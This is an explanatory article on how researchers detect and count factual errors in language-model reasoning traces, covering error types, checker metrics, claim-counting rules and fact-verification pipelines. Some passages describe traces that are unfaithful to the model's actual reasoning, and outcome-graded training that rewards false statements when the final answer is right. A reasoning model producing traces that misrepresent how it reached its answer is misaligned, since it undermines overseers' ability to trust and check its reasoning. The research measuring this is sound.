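# Detecting and measuring factual errors inside language-model reasoning traces

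## What a factual error in a reasoning trace is, and why the final answer does not reveal it

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. This written work is the reasoning trace, and the text after it, which goes to the user or an automatic grader, is the final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made this format common. Earlier models could often be prompted to produce something similar by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, a form of chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning models do it without being asked. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most reasoning models have the same structure as ordinary chat models; the difference comes from training.

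The same survey gives a very short example. A juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, half of the golf balls are blue, and the model has to say how many blue golf balls there are. The trace calculates 16 / 2 = 8 golf balls, then 8 / 2 = 4 blue golf balls, and the final answer is 4. Traces on hard problems are much longer and messier, with guesses, restarts and retracted statements, which the model later withdraws or corrects in the same trace.

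A rollout is one sampled output, including both the trace and the answer. Sampling involves chance, so one question can produce many different rollouts. Researchers usually examine a trace by splitting it into steps (sentences, paragraphs or numbered moves) or into smaller atomic claims, each containing one piece of information that can be true or false by itself. For example, "Everest is in Nepal and is 3,000 metres tall" is one step with two atomic claims, the second of which is false.

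### How outcome-graded training treats the trace

Reasoning models get much of their skill from outcome-graded training, a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on the final answer, not the trace. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, describe the usual rule, which gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several rollouts for one question and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two rollouts out of eight end in the right answer, those two each get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six each get about −0.6. The advantage applies to every token (word or word fragment) in the rollout, and training makes those tokens more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.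 Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, illustrate the consequence with a question whose right answer is Mount Everest. The trace puts Everest in Arizona and gives its height as 3,000 metres, then backs away from both claims. Because the final answer is right, the whole rollout is rewarded, including the false statements.

### Kinds of error

Four kinds of fault turn up in traces:

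- a false statement about the world: "Mount Everest is in Arizona";
- a statement that the given document does not support: the document covers only the drummer Buddy Rich's birthplace, and the trace adds the date of his first concert;
- a wrong calculation: "568 − 360 = 218";
- an invalid inference from true premises: "every golf ball in this bag is white, and this ball from the bag is white, so it is a golf ball".

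False statements, unsupported statements and wrong calculations all count as factual errors here. An invalid inference counts only if its conclusion is false or unsupported. For example, it is invalid to infer that a ball is a golf ball because it is white, but the ball may well be a golf ball.

Real cases are harder to classify. *ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), is a collection of 3,400 machine-written solutions to mathematics problems in which human experts marked the earliest faulty step. One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model's solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then applies the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two sides have opposite signs. This gives cos(−28°), which the next step turns into cos 28°, a valid step by itself. The final answer is wrong because n should be 152. The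 faulty step could be classified as a false statement, a misapplied concept or an algebra error. Zheng and colleagues list mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors as guidance, but they did not ask their experts to record a type because they judged the classification intractable.

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) derived eight categories of reasoning error for questions that come with documents. They had a language model criticise reasoning steps in free text, clustered more than 30,000 criticisms into 138 groups, and merged these by hand into the eight categories. Four concern inference, such as reversing cause and effect or drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow. The other four concern evidence: making a claim without support, contradicting the document, attaching a fact to the wrong person or thing, and saying information is missing when it is there.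 Which kind of error appears depends largely on the task. Inference failures made up at least 98% of the errors in exam-style logic questions, while mishandled evidence made up at least 97% in questions that require combining several passages. These shares rest on one model's criticisms, not human labels, but the difference between the two kinds of question is probably too large for labelling noise to explain.

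Whether a claim is true and whether a document supports it are separate questions. A date recalled correctly from memory is unsupported if the document omits it, while a misprint copied from the document is supported but false. Li and Ng partly separate these cases by labelling each sentence according to whether the evidence entails it, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The neutral label also covers filler such as "Wait" and "Aha". *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) instead uses a rubric with a single factuality mark from 1 to 5, which is lowered by both invented facts and unsupported assumptions. A low mark therefore does not show whether the model made something up or merely went beyond the problem text.

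### Factuality, validity, faithfulness and utility

Researchers have not settled on a shared vocabulary, and they use the names of several properties interchangeably. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sort the criteria for judging a reasoning step into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. They treat these as independent, though one step can fail several at once.

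Groundedness is the criterion closest to factuality. A step is grounded if it is true according to the query, which here means the question and any retrieved documents. The step "Albert Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps say he was born in 1879 and died at 76. If the model had no documents and the trace never mentions his birth or age, the step is still false, but neither test clearly catches it. Much of what a model writes on a general-knowledge question likewise can't be checked against the query or earlier steps, so factuality has to include truth about the world as well as agreement with the input.

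A step is valid if it follows from what came before. The step from cos(−28°) to cos 28° is valid, although the steps leading up to it had already gone wrong. The golf-ball inference is invalid even if its conclusion happens to be true. In mathematics, validity also covers accurate calculation, so a wrong sum is both a validity failure and a factual error. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, calls a trace valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. It recommends mechanical checks where they exist, such as redoing the arithmetic or checking a formal proof, and treats grading by rubric as weaker evidence. Coherence is a related but looser criterion. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step explains where 42 came from, but it contains nothing false.

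Faithfulness causes the most confusion. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model actually relied on. They test this by changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes. A trace containing an invented date can be faithful if the model used that date to reach its answer. It is also possible for a derivation to be flawless but play no part in producing the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) look for this second case in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting the trace off at successive points and forcing an early answer. If the answer is already about as likely after a few words as after the full trace, the rest of the trace contributed little. After outcome-graded training of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, their score for the trace's causal importance was below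 0.1, close to the minimum of zero, on 18 of 40 tasks. Checking every sentence in those traces for factual errors would not show how little the traces affected the answers.

Other authors use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with a source. Pham and colleagues distinguish "process faithfulness" from "context faithfulness", and their benchmark measures context faithfulness. Wang and colleagues also cite work that applies "unfaithful" to any case where the answer is right and the reasoning is not. A published count of unfaithful traces is therefore not necessarily a count of factual errors. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts judge whether traces reflected the model's actual reasoning, and the experts found 185 unfaithful traces among 790 with correct answers. The most common warning sign across all the unfaithful traces was skipped steps, at about 24%. A trace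 can skip steps without containing a false sentence, so the 185 unfaithful traces do not give a rate of factual errors.

A step has utility if it helps to reach the right answer. In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four numbers, say 4, 5, 6 and 7. The step 5 + 7 = 12 is true and useful, since 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The step 5 × 7 = 35 is also true, but the player can't make 24 from 35, 4 and 6. Some methods score a step by the estimated chance of reaching the right answer from that point. This needs only an answer key, but it measures the step's utility rather than its truth. A false remark that is soon retracted may leave the chance unchanged.

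### Four combinations of trace and answer

A reasoning trace can be sound or faulty, whether its final answer is right or wrong. Scoring only the answer assesses the trace correctly when both are good or both are bad, but it gives a faulty trace with a right answer the same full mark as a sound trace with that answer.

Right answers reached through faulty steps are common enough to matter. Zheng and colleagues' experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set. Pham and colleagues report the reverse proportion. Of the traces with at least one step that the document did not support, 49.5% still reached the right answer. They built their test set from traces on which model judges had disagreed, so it does not represent ordinary output.

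The final answer can be right despite a factual error in the trace, either because the model retracts the error, as with Everest, or because the error is in an aside that the answer doesn't depend on. Sometimes the model did not need the trace. On the tasks where Yu and colleagues found the trace both unimportant to the answer and too vague for an outside reader to recover the answer from it, training the model to answer directly gave similar or better accuracy. The model can also reach the right answer by luck. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model continues afresh from the first 90% of a trace that had led to a right answer, and some of the continuations end in a wrong one. Such traces may fail to establish the answer without containing anything false, so a checker that looks only for false statements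 can miss a lucky guess.

In mathematics, a sound trace rarely ends in a wrong answer, because correct steps carried through to the end should give the correct result. Zheng and colleagues found this in under 1% of cases, which they discarded. It can happen more easily in other domains, because a trace can consist of true statements that do not settle the question. In the double-rollout experiment, a substantial fraction of wrong-answer rollouts also contained traces that were on the right path to a solution. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that any particular statement in the trace is false.

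### Measuring how well a checker works

Finding errors in the trace itself takes a checker, meaning any procedure, human or automatic, that labels a claim, step or trace as correct or faulty. To judge the checker, one compares its labels with labels that one has reason to trust. Suppose that 200 steps have trusted labels, with these invented results:

| | Checker flags | Checker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
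| Faulty steps | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct steps | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of faulty steps that the checker flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of correct steps that it passes, here 140 of 160, or 87.5%. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are faulty, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 85%, only five percentage points higher than that of a checker that passes every step.

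Precision depends on how common errors are. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 4 steps are faulty against the same 160 correct ones, the checker finds 3 of the 4 and still raises 20 false alarms, so precision drops to 13%. A checker that works well on test data with many errors can therefore raise mostly false alarms on traces with few.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. For the table, F1 is 0.67 if a "hit" means catching a faulty step and 0.90 if it means recognising a correct one. *ProcessBench* instead defines F1 as the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, which gives 0.81 for the table. F1 scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

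Many detectors give a score instead of a verdict, and the user picks a threshold above which a step counts as faulty. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots this trade-off, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random faulty step above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If two faulty steps score 0.9 and 0.4 and three correct steps score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the faulty step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and AUROC is 0.83. Unlike precision, AUROC does not change with the share of faulty steps, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms where errors are rare.

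## Choosing the traces and deciding what counts as an error

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of things that could have been wrong. Before checking anything, a researcher has to choose which traces to read and decide how to count both. For a single short trace, reasonable ways of counting can give an error rate anywhere from 10% to 100%.

### Which rollouts to sample

Researchers can read all of a model's rollouts or only those that end in the right answer. Atmakuru and Goyal took their error rates and their main collection of false statements from right-answer rollouts, because they wanted to identify the false statements that outcome-graded training rewards. They used a separate collection from wrong-answer rollouts as a control. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked whether false statements in a trace are associated with wrong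 answers, so they needed both kinds of rollout. They sampled 100 rollouts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for each of 2,000 short factual questions, half from SimpleQA-Verified and half from EntityQuestions, and checked the facts in every trace.

Traces that reach the right answer will usually contain fewer errors than the rest. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the traces with no false fact reached the right answer, against 32.2% of those with at least one. Suppose half of a model's traces contain a false fact. Out of 1,000 traces, about 356 clean ones and 161 faulty ones would reach the right answer, so only 31% of right-answer traces would be faulty, compared with 50% of all traces and 70% of wrong-answer traces. The error rate among right-answer traces measures how much falsehood an answer-only grader accepts, but it's a poor estimate of the rate across all the model's traces.

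Part of this gap comes from question difficulty. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a hard question can make a model both invent facts and miss the answer. When they compared clean and faulty traces for the same question, the faulty ones still reached the right answer less often, but the gap looked smaller. A line fitted through the EntityQuestions results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference.

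Difficulty also matters because easy questions supply more of the right answers. Suppose a model gets an easy question right in 90 of 100 rollouts and a hard one right in 5 of 100. Suppose also that 10% of the traces on the easy question and 60% on the hard one are faulty, whether or not the final answer is right. Pooling all the right-answer rollouts gives 12 faulty traces out of 95, or 13%. Drawing one right-answer rollout per question gives 35% on average.

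Atmakuru and Goyal drew one trace per question. They also dropped every question that the model got right in all eight of its rollouts or in none, since those questions have no effect on training. This removes the questions that are easiest and hardest for that particular model, so a difference between two models' error rates partly reflects a difference in the questions. It would be fairer to use the same questions for both models and report the rate separately for each level of difficulty.

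Two other details of their sample could affect the rate. They limited each rollout on trivia questions to 1,024 tokens, so the sample of right answers excludes the longest traces, those that reached the limit before giving an answer. They also measured sentence-level rates on 200 rollouts per model, taken from those they had used to build a collection of false facts. It's unclear from their description whether they took only rollouts in which they had already found a false fact. If they did, every trace in the sample contained an error from the start, and the rate is too high for ordinary right-answer traces.

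### Which developers provide the raw trace

As of October 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives users the raw traces of its hosted models. Anthropic states in its documentation that the "thinking" text it returns is always a summary, and that many of its models return none unless the user asks for it. It was already returning summaries from its Claude 4 models in 2025. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return raw traces from gpt-oss, its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being", and OpenAI's current guide still describes their reasoning tokens as internal.

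Developers guard traces partly to prevent distillation, which means training another model on a model's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* cites distillation as the reason that, on several recent models, new accounts can no longer edit the messages around a block of thinking during a conversation. This further restriction also makes it harder to test how changes to the context affect the reasoning.

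Much of the independent evidence comes from open-weight models, because whoever runs one can see every token it generates. Atmakuru and Goyal used Qwen3 and Olmo models with at most 30 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, studied Gemini traces but do not say whether these were raw. Outsiders can't currently measure how often the raw traces of the latest GPT and Claude models contain errors.

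A summary is no substitute for the full trace, because summarizing changes both the errors and the number of statements. A trace might contain several wrong dates before the right one, and the summary might give only the right one. The summarizer could also introduce errors. The summary's length is a poor guide to the trace's length, since Anthropic noted in 2025 that the limit users set on thinking tokens applied to the full trace and not to the summary. If the thinking text comes back empty, the trace is missing, and a script that scores the empty text as error-free can make the model look more accurate than it is.

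### The unit of counting

In an invented example of how the counting choices work, a model is asked how old Marie Curie was when she received her second Nobel Prize, and its final answer, 44, is right.

| Sentence in the trace | Atomic claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user wants her age at the second prize. | None | None |
| 2. She was born in Warsaw in 1867. | Born in Warsaw; born in 1867 | None |
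| 3. Her second prize was in Physics, in 1911. | Second prize in Physics; second prize in 1911 | Second prize in Physics |
| 4. Wait, it was Chemistry; the Physics prize was in 1903. | Second prize in Chemistry; Physics prize in 1903 | None |
| 5. She shared the 1911 prize with Pierre Curie. | Shared with Pierre | Shared with Pierre |
| 6. 1911 − 1867 = 43. | The difference is 43 | The difference is 43 |
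| 7. She turned 44 that November, before the ceremony, so 44. | Turned 44 in November 1911; ceremony came later | None |

Curie received the 1911 prize alone, five years after Pierre's death, and 1911 − 1867 is 44. The trace therefore has three false claims, in three different sentences. The rate depends on the counting rule:

| Counting rule | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 3 of 7 | 43% |
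| Sentences with factual content | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Atomic claims | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Atomic claims, with corrected ones excused | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Whole traces | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Sentences are easy to separate, but a whole sentence counts as an error if any part of it is false. Sentence 3 has the right year and the wrong subject, so it counts as one error and gets no credit for the year. Atomic claims let the year and the subject be scored separately, but they require more decisions about where one claim ends and the next begins. The table leaves out the closing "so 44" because it follows from the rest of sentence 7. Someone who counts it as an eleventh claim gets 3 of 11, or 27%.

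A step can be longer than a sentence, and some benchmarks label only part of the trace. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues had experts mark only the earliest faulty step, so the Curie trace would be marked at sentence 3 and the errors in sentences 5 and 6 would go unrecorded. These labels can show what share of traces contain an error, but not what share of steps do.

Gekhman and colleagues label a whole trace as hallucinated if it contains at least one incorrect fact. This label is simple and suits their comparison with the final answer, but it depends heavily on the trace's length. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, 26% of traces with 10 claims contain an error, compared with 95% of traces with 100 claims. A model that writes longer traces can therefore look much worse at trace level without being any less accurate per claim.

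### Plans, restatements and repeats

Much of a trace contains no factual claims. Atmakuru and Goyal gave sentences without factual information a third label, separate from hallucinated and non-hallucinated, but they do not say whether they included those sentences in the denominator of the error rate. For the Curie trace, the rate is 43% with sentence 1 included and 50% without it. The difference grows with the amount of filler. Adding seven more sentences like "Let me think" would lower the first rate to 3 of 14 (21%) and leave the second at 3 of 6.

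Gekhman and colleagues filter in three stages, each using a language model. They first extract only complete sentences that state a specific piece of information and make sense on their own, which excludes search plans, bare names and remarks such as "The user wants to know the author of a paper". They then remove a fact if the question already contains everything in it. A fact that adds anything new stays, so "her second Nobel Prize was in 1911" would stay because the question gives no year. Removing restatements is sensible, because a model can copy from the question correctly without knowing anything. But throwing out every remark about the question is risky, because some of those remarks are wrong. If sentence 1 had said that the user wanted Curie's age at her first prize, it would have misstated the question, and a filter for planning text would probably have hidden the error.

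The last stage removes statements that give away either the correct answer or the one the model chose. This made sense for Gekhman and colleagues, who were also testing whether related facts help the model recall an answer, because a list containing the answer would have spoiled the test. But when the aim is to count errors, the filter removes some that should be counted. If a trace wrongly concludes that Curie was 43 and the final answer is 43, the filter deletes that conclusion.

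Repeated claims also need a rule. Reasoning models often go back over their work, and a trace that restates Curie's birth year, the prize year and the subject before answering adds three true claims, which lowers the claim-level error rate from 30% to 23%. Counting each distinct claim once prevents this, but counting every occurrence is better if the aim is to describe the text that someone would read or train on.

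### Unverifiable statements and the denominator

Suppose the trace also said that Curie wrote to her sister on the morning of the ceremony. This may well be true, but a search might find no evidence either way. In their web checks, Atmakuru and Goyal wanted to collect only clear falsehoods, so they told the checking model to mark a claim as true if it was partly true, extremely vague or impossible to verify. Under that rule, the Curie trace has 3 errors in 11 claims, or 27%. The rule also counts an invention as true if nobody has written about it. Gekhman and colleagues told their model to mark a claim as incorrect if it found no evidence. That gives 4 errors in 11 claims, or 36%, but it counts obscure truths as errors.

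A single study can use both rules. For their sentence-level rates on questions about stories, Atmakuru and Goyal labelled a sentence as hallucinated if the story did not support it, so unverifiable details counted as hallucinations.

The checking model in Gekhman and colleagues' study could also abstain, either because a claim made no sense on its own or because the evidence was inconclusive. They discarded traces with facts it could not verify, as well as traces with no facts. This makes the labels more reliable but can skew the sample toward traces with fewer claims. If the checker abstains on 2% of claims and one abstention is enough to discard a trace, about 82% of traces with 10 claims remain, but only 13% of those with 100. It is better to keep these traces when publishing an error rate and report unverifiable claims as a separate category. The Curie trace with the letter would then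 have three false claims, one unverifiable claim and seven true ones, and a reader could see that its error rate is between 27% and 36%.

The denominator also depends on how a researcher combines traces. If one trace has 2 sentences and another has 20, and each contains one false sentence, pooling the sentences gives an error rate of 2 in 22, or 9%, while averaging the two traces' rates gives 27.5%. Unlike averaging, which weights every trace equally, pooling gives longer traces more weight. This matters in practice because trace length varies widely between tasks. In Atmakuru and Goyal's study, the 200 traces from Qwen3-4B, the smallest Qwen model they tested, averaged about 2 sentences each on the story questions and about 11 on the trivia questions.

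### Retracted statements

Sentence 3 gives the wrong subject for Curie's second prize, and sentence 4 corrects it. Researchers disagree about whether the trace still counts as containing an error. Atmakuru and Goyal argue that it is unclear what factuality means here. If a model retracts every false statement in a trace, the trace is arguably factual as a whole, but each of those statements is still false. They do not settle the question, and they warn that penalizing every false statement during training might suppress the exploring and backtracking that make reasoning effective.

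One reason to count retracted statements as errors is that a false sentence can still mislead someone who reads an extract, or affect a model trained on the trace, even if the trace corrects it later. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models memorized the claims they had retracted about as strongly as those they had not. Excusing retractions also requires judging whether each false claim was retracted, and that judgement can be wrong. When one of the two authors checked a language model's labels on 200 claims, the labels were right for 87% of the claims marked as retracted and 91% of those marked as left standing.

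The argument against counting every false statement as an error is that reasoning models search by writing down candidates and rejecting them. For example, one model might write down three wrong prize subjects, reject each and arrive at Chemistry, the correct answer, while another writes Physics and moves on. The first trace would have three errors and the second only one. This measure favours models that commit to their first guess and penalizes the self-correction that a user would want.

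Both arguments are sound. The total number of false claims matters for training data, but the false claims left uncorrected at the end matter more to a person deciding whether to rely on the reasoning. Researchers should report both numbers. For the Curie trace, they would report that 3 of 10 claims are false as written and that 1 of 10 is false and never corrected.

The second figure depends on what counts as a correction. Sentence 4 openly withdraws the Physics claim, but the trace never withdraws "1911 − 1867 = 43". Sentence 7 arrives at 44 by another route, and reads as if Curie's birthday accounted for the missing year. Atmakuru and Goyal told their labelling model to count a claim as uncorrected only if the trace never revises, corrects or replaces it. By that test the 43 is corrected, because 44 replaces it, and only the claim about Pierre remains uncorrected, which gives 1 of 10.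 A rule that required an open withdrawal would give 2 of 10. Corrected claims should also stay in the denominator, since removing them would turn 1 of 10 into 1 of 8.

Whether a trace counts as faulty can depend on whether retracted statements count as errors. The Curie trace is faulty either way because of the claim about Pierre in sentence 5. Without that sentence, it would be faulty only if retracted statements counted.

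### Guesses and stated certainty

Models also hedge their claims. Atmakuru and Goyal reproduce a trace about the island between the two largest waterfalls at Niagara. The model first writes that the two largest are "probably" the Horseshoe and Bridal Veil Falls, then changes the second to the American Falls. Later it correctly writes that there is an island called Luna Island, but adds that it is unsure. Hedging is therefore distinct from retraction, since a trace can hedge a true claim or state a false one without hedging and later withdraw it.

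A supposition should not count as an error. "Suppose the prize was in Physics" asserts nothing, and a proof by contradiction has to start from something false. "It was probably Physics" does weakly assert something. The hedged claim is false, but a speaker who says "probably" expects to be wrong some of the time, so a single case isn't enough to judge whether the hedge was appropriate. Judging that requires comparing how often hedged and confident claims turn out to be true across many cases.

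Xu (2026), in *Can You Trust What I Think?*, makes this comparison for biographies. She had reasoning models write about people in an existing biography benchmark. These were smaller Llama and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model. A language model then labelled each sentence of the trace as planning or factual reasoning. Xu discarded the planning sentences, which covered how to answer, comments on the process and choices of wording. The language model labelled each remaining sentence as speculation, low certainty or high certainty, based on its hedges. Xu split these sentences into atomic claims, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and matched each claim in the finished biography to the trace sentences that supported it.

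The models carried high-certainty claims over into the biography most often, but they included speculative and low-certainty claims only slightly less often. A claim hedged in the trace can therefore appear in the biography without its hedge. Claims stated with more certainty were somewhat more likely to be true, but only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. Removing claims from the biography when their only support was speculative or uncertain could raise the share of true ones, but would leave fewer facts. Xu calls the results preliminary and reports them without numbers, for one dataset and one family of models, so we can't tell how large these effects are.

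Even so, they are a reason to count a false claim as an error even when the model hedged it. In the smallest models the hedges apparently carried little information, and excusing hedged errors would lower the error rate of any model that habitually writes "maybe". Counting hedged claims and reporting an error rate for each level of certainty avoids this. It also shows whether the hedges are informative, since a model that hedges well should be wrong more often when it writes "maybe".

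Xu's certainty labels are less suitable here because they apply to sentences, while the truth check applies to atomic claims. In "She was born in Warsaw, I think in 1867", the hedge covers only the year, but both claims would get the same label. Labelling each claim's certainty after splitting the sentence would avoid this, if the split keeps the hedge with the right claim.

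## Extracting claims and checking them against sources

The most direct way to check the facts in a reasoning trace is to split the text into atomic claims, search for evidence on each one and record a verdict. Researchers first developed this method for long final answers. FActScore (2023) compares atomic claims with Wikipedia, SAFE (2024) looks them up with a search engine, and VeriScore (2024) leaves out claims that no source could settle. A trace needs more care because it mixes assertions with plans, guesses and retracted statements. The extraction step has to skip the plans and record where each claim appeared.

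### From a trace to a list of verdicts

A language model normally extracts the claims, and the result depends heavily on its instructions. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use outside tools, tells the extractor to list every distinct assertion that could be true or false, split compound sentences, and include unnecessary claims rather than risk missing any. The extractor also records the passage behind each claim. In a trace, that passage helps show whether the reasoning model was asserting the claim or only considering it.

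The extractor can use its own knowledge to correct an error in the trace. If the Curie trace lists her second prize as Physics, the extractor might write "Chemistry", and the check would miss the error. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by instructing the extractor to copy each claim exactly, however implausible, and to use no outside knowledge. It also limits the extractor to ten claims per answer, or fewer if the answer is only a sentence or two long. That may be enough for a short answer, but a trace with 100 claims would lose 90 of them.

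Each claim then has to make sense by itself, because the verifier, the model that compares it with the evidence, may be given nothing else from the trace. "It was Chemistry" has to become "Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was in Chemistry". Rewriting claims this way takes some interpretation, which is hard to combine with exact copying. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, a method that extracts a claim only when there is high confidence about what the text means. The paper also evaluates extraction separately from fact-checking, using measures that include coverage (how much of the text's factual content the claims capture) and decontextualization (whether the claims keep their meaning outside the text). Claimify did better than earlier methods, though on an evaluation that the same researchers designed. Skipping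 ambiguous sentences should reduce wrong verdicts, but it leaves those sentences unchecked, and traces contain many clipped remarks such as "no, that was 1903".

The next steps are to remove restatements of the question, retrieve evidence from the web or a fixed set of documents, and have the verifier give a verdict. For the Curie trace, with the unverifiable letter to her sister added, some of the results would be:

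| In the trace | Claim to check | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She was born in Warsaw in 1867" | Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Biographies give 1867 | Correct |
| "Her second prize was in Physics" | Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was in Physics | Nobel records give Chemistry | Incorrect |
| "She shared the 1911 prize with Pierre Curie" | Marie Curie shared her 1911 Nobel Prize with Pierre Curie | Nobel records list her alone | Incorrect |
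| "She wrote to her sister that morning" | Marie Curie wrote to her sister on the morning of the 1911 ceremony | None found | Depends on the rule |

The calculation "1911 − 1867 = 43" has to be redone rather than looked up. The last step is to combine the verdicts into a rate, using the researcher's chosen counting rule.

### Checking every fact in every trace

Gekhman and colleagues ran the whole procedure in March 2026 on their 200,000 traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same model did much of the checking, with help from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro:

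1. Pro extracts complete, self-contained facts from the trace. The researchers chose the stronger model because the whole analysis depends on this step.
2. Flash removes facts that only repeat the question.
3. Pro removes statements that give away the answer, once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model gave.
4. Flash converts what remains into a list that a program can read.
5. Flash, now with web search, checks each fact in a separate call.

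The prompt for the final check contains one fact and nothing else from the trace. This stops one claim from colouring the verdict on another, but it also means that the checker can't look back to see what an unclear claim referred to. Flash gives one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When Flash gives it | What happens to the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It finds supporting evidence | Counts as clean if all its facts are correct |
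| Incorrect | It finds contradicting evidence, or no evidence | Counts as hallucinated |
| Illegal | The fact makes no sense without more context | Discarded |
| Unknown | The evidence is inconclusive | Discarded |

Treating missing evidence as proof of falsehood inflates the measured error rate. Suppose that 3% of a model's claims are false and that the search finds nothing for 2% of the true ones. Among traces with ten claims, about 26% would contain an error, but the checker would label 40% as hallucinated. However, the rule catches many inventions that a checker would miss if it required contradicting evidence. If a model invents a minor historical figure, for example, there will probably be no web page denying that the person existed.

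Discarding traces with illegal or unknown facts probably lowers the measured share of traces with an error, because it mostly removes long traces, which are also the most likely to contain a false fact. In a hypothetical sample, half the traces have 10 claims and half have 100, with 3% of claims false and another 2% unverifiable. About 61% of all the traces contain an error, but only about 36% of those left after discarding do. Keeping the discarded traces that also contain a known false fact, which is enough to label them, would make the rate too high, because similar traces with no known error would still be discarded.

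Discarding traces with no extracted facts raises the hallucination rate, because those traces would otherwise count as clean. Filtering out statements of the answer lowers the rate, since some of them are false. But without that filter, any trace that stated a wrong answer would count as hallucinated, and false facts would be linked to wrong answers partly by definition.

On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the clean traces reached the right answer, compared with 26.4% of the hallucinated ones. Wrong labels also affect this comparison. If the checker flags obscure but true claims at random, it moves some clean traces into the hallucinated group and makes the gap look smaller. If such claims come up mostly on hard questions, the gap in the pooled figures could instead look larger.

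To test the verdicts, the researchers checked ten facts that Flash had labelled correct and ten labelled incorrect, and agreed with all 20 labels. Twenty facts are too few to rule out a sizeable error rate. The test also used only facts that Pro had already extracted, so it could not reveal false statements that Pro had missed or silently corrected.

### Searching only for suspicious claims

Searching separately for every fact would have taken the audit a million calls if the 200,000 traces had averaged five facts each. For their trivia questions, Atmakuru and Goyal used a two-stage method that needed fewer searches. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, first processed the question, the trace and the answer, and flagged three statements as possibly false. It then searched the web for evidence on only those three. If the search confirmed that any were false, the researchers kept one of the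 false statements at random. If all three were true, they dropped the trace.

The complete process cost about $35 for each set of trivia facts, including turning every false fact into a multiple-choice question for the memorization tests. The sets from training questions held 552 to 1,003 false facts, depending on the model, so each false fact cost roughly three to six cents. Each set for the story questions cost about $10, because GPT-4.1-mini could compare the trace with the story without searching.

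One of the two authors looked up 200 of the flagged trivia facts and found that 98% were false, which is a measure of the method's precision. The method is therefore a good way to collect examples, but it can't give an error rate. A trace with one false claim out of 20 and a trace with 12 out of 20 each contribute one false fact to the collection. The three candidates are also the statements that looked most suspicious, so two false ones out of three would not mean that two-thirds of the trace was false. The method's sensitivity is unknown, since the check covered only flagged facts and a trace whose three candidates are all true may still contain a false statement that GPT-4.1-mini didn't pick.

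The share of traces with a confirmed false statement is at best a rough lower bound on the share of faulty traces. A researcher with the same search budget could instead extract all the claims, which needs no searching, and then check three chosen at random from each trace. This would find fewer false facts per dollar but give a fair estimate of the average error rate per trace.

### Correcting claims while the model is still reasoning

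Both of these methods check finished traces. *CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that intervenes while the model is still writing. After each paragraph, a second model extracts the factual claims that bear on the question. The system gives this second model the question and the new paragraph, but leaves out the earlier paragraphs to avoid noise from them. It then searches a document collection with the question and with each claim, and takes the top three documents from each search.

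The second model then reads the paragraph alongside these documents and changes as few words as it can to correct factual errors. If the facts are right or the documents contain nothing relevant, it leaves the paragraph unchanged. The reasoning model continues from the checked text, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

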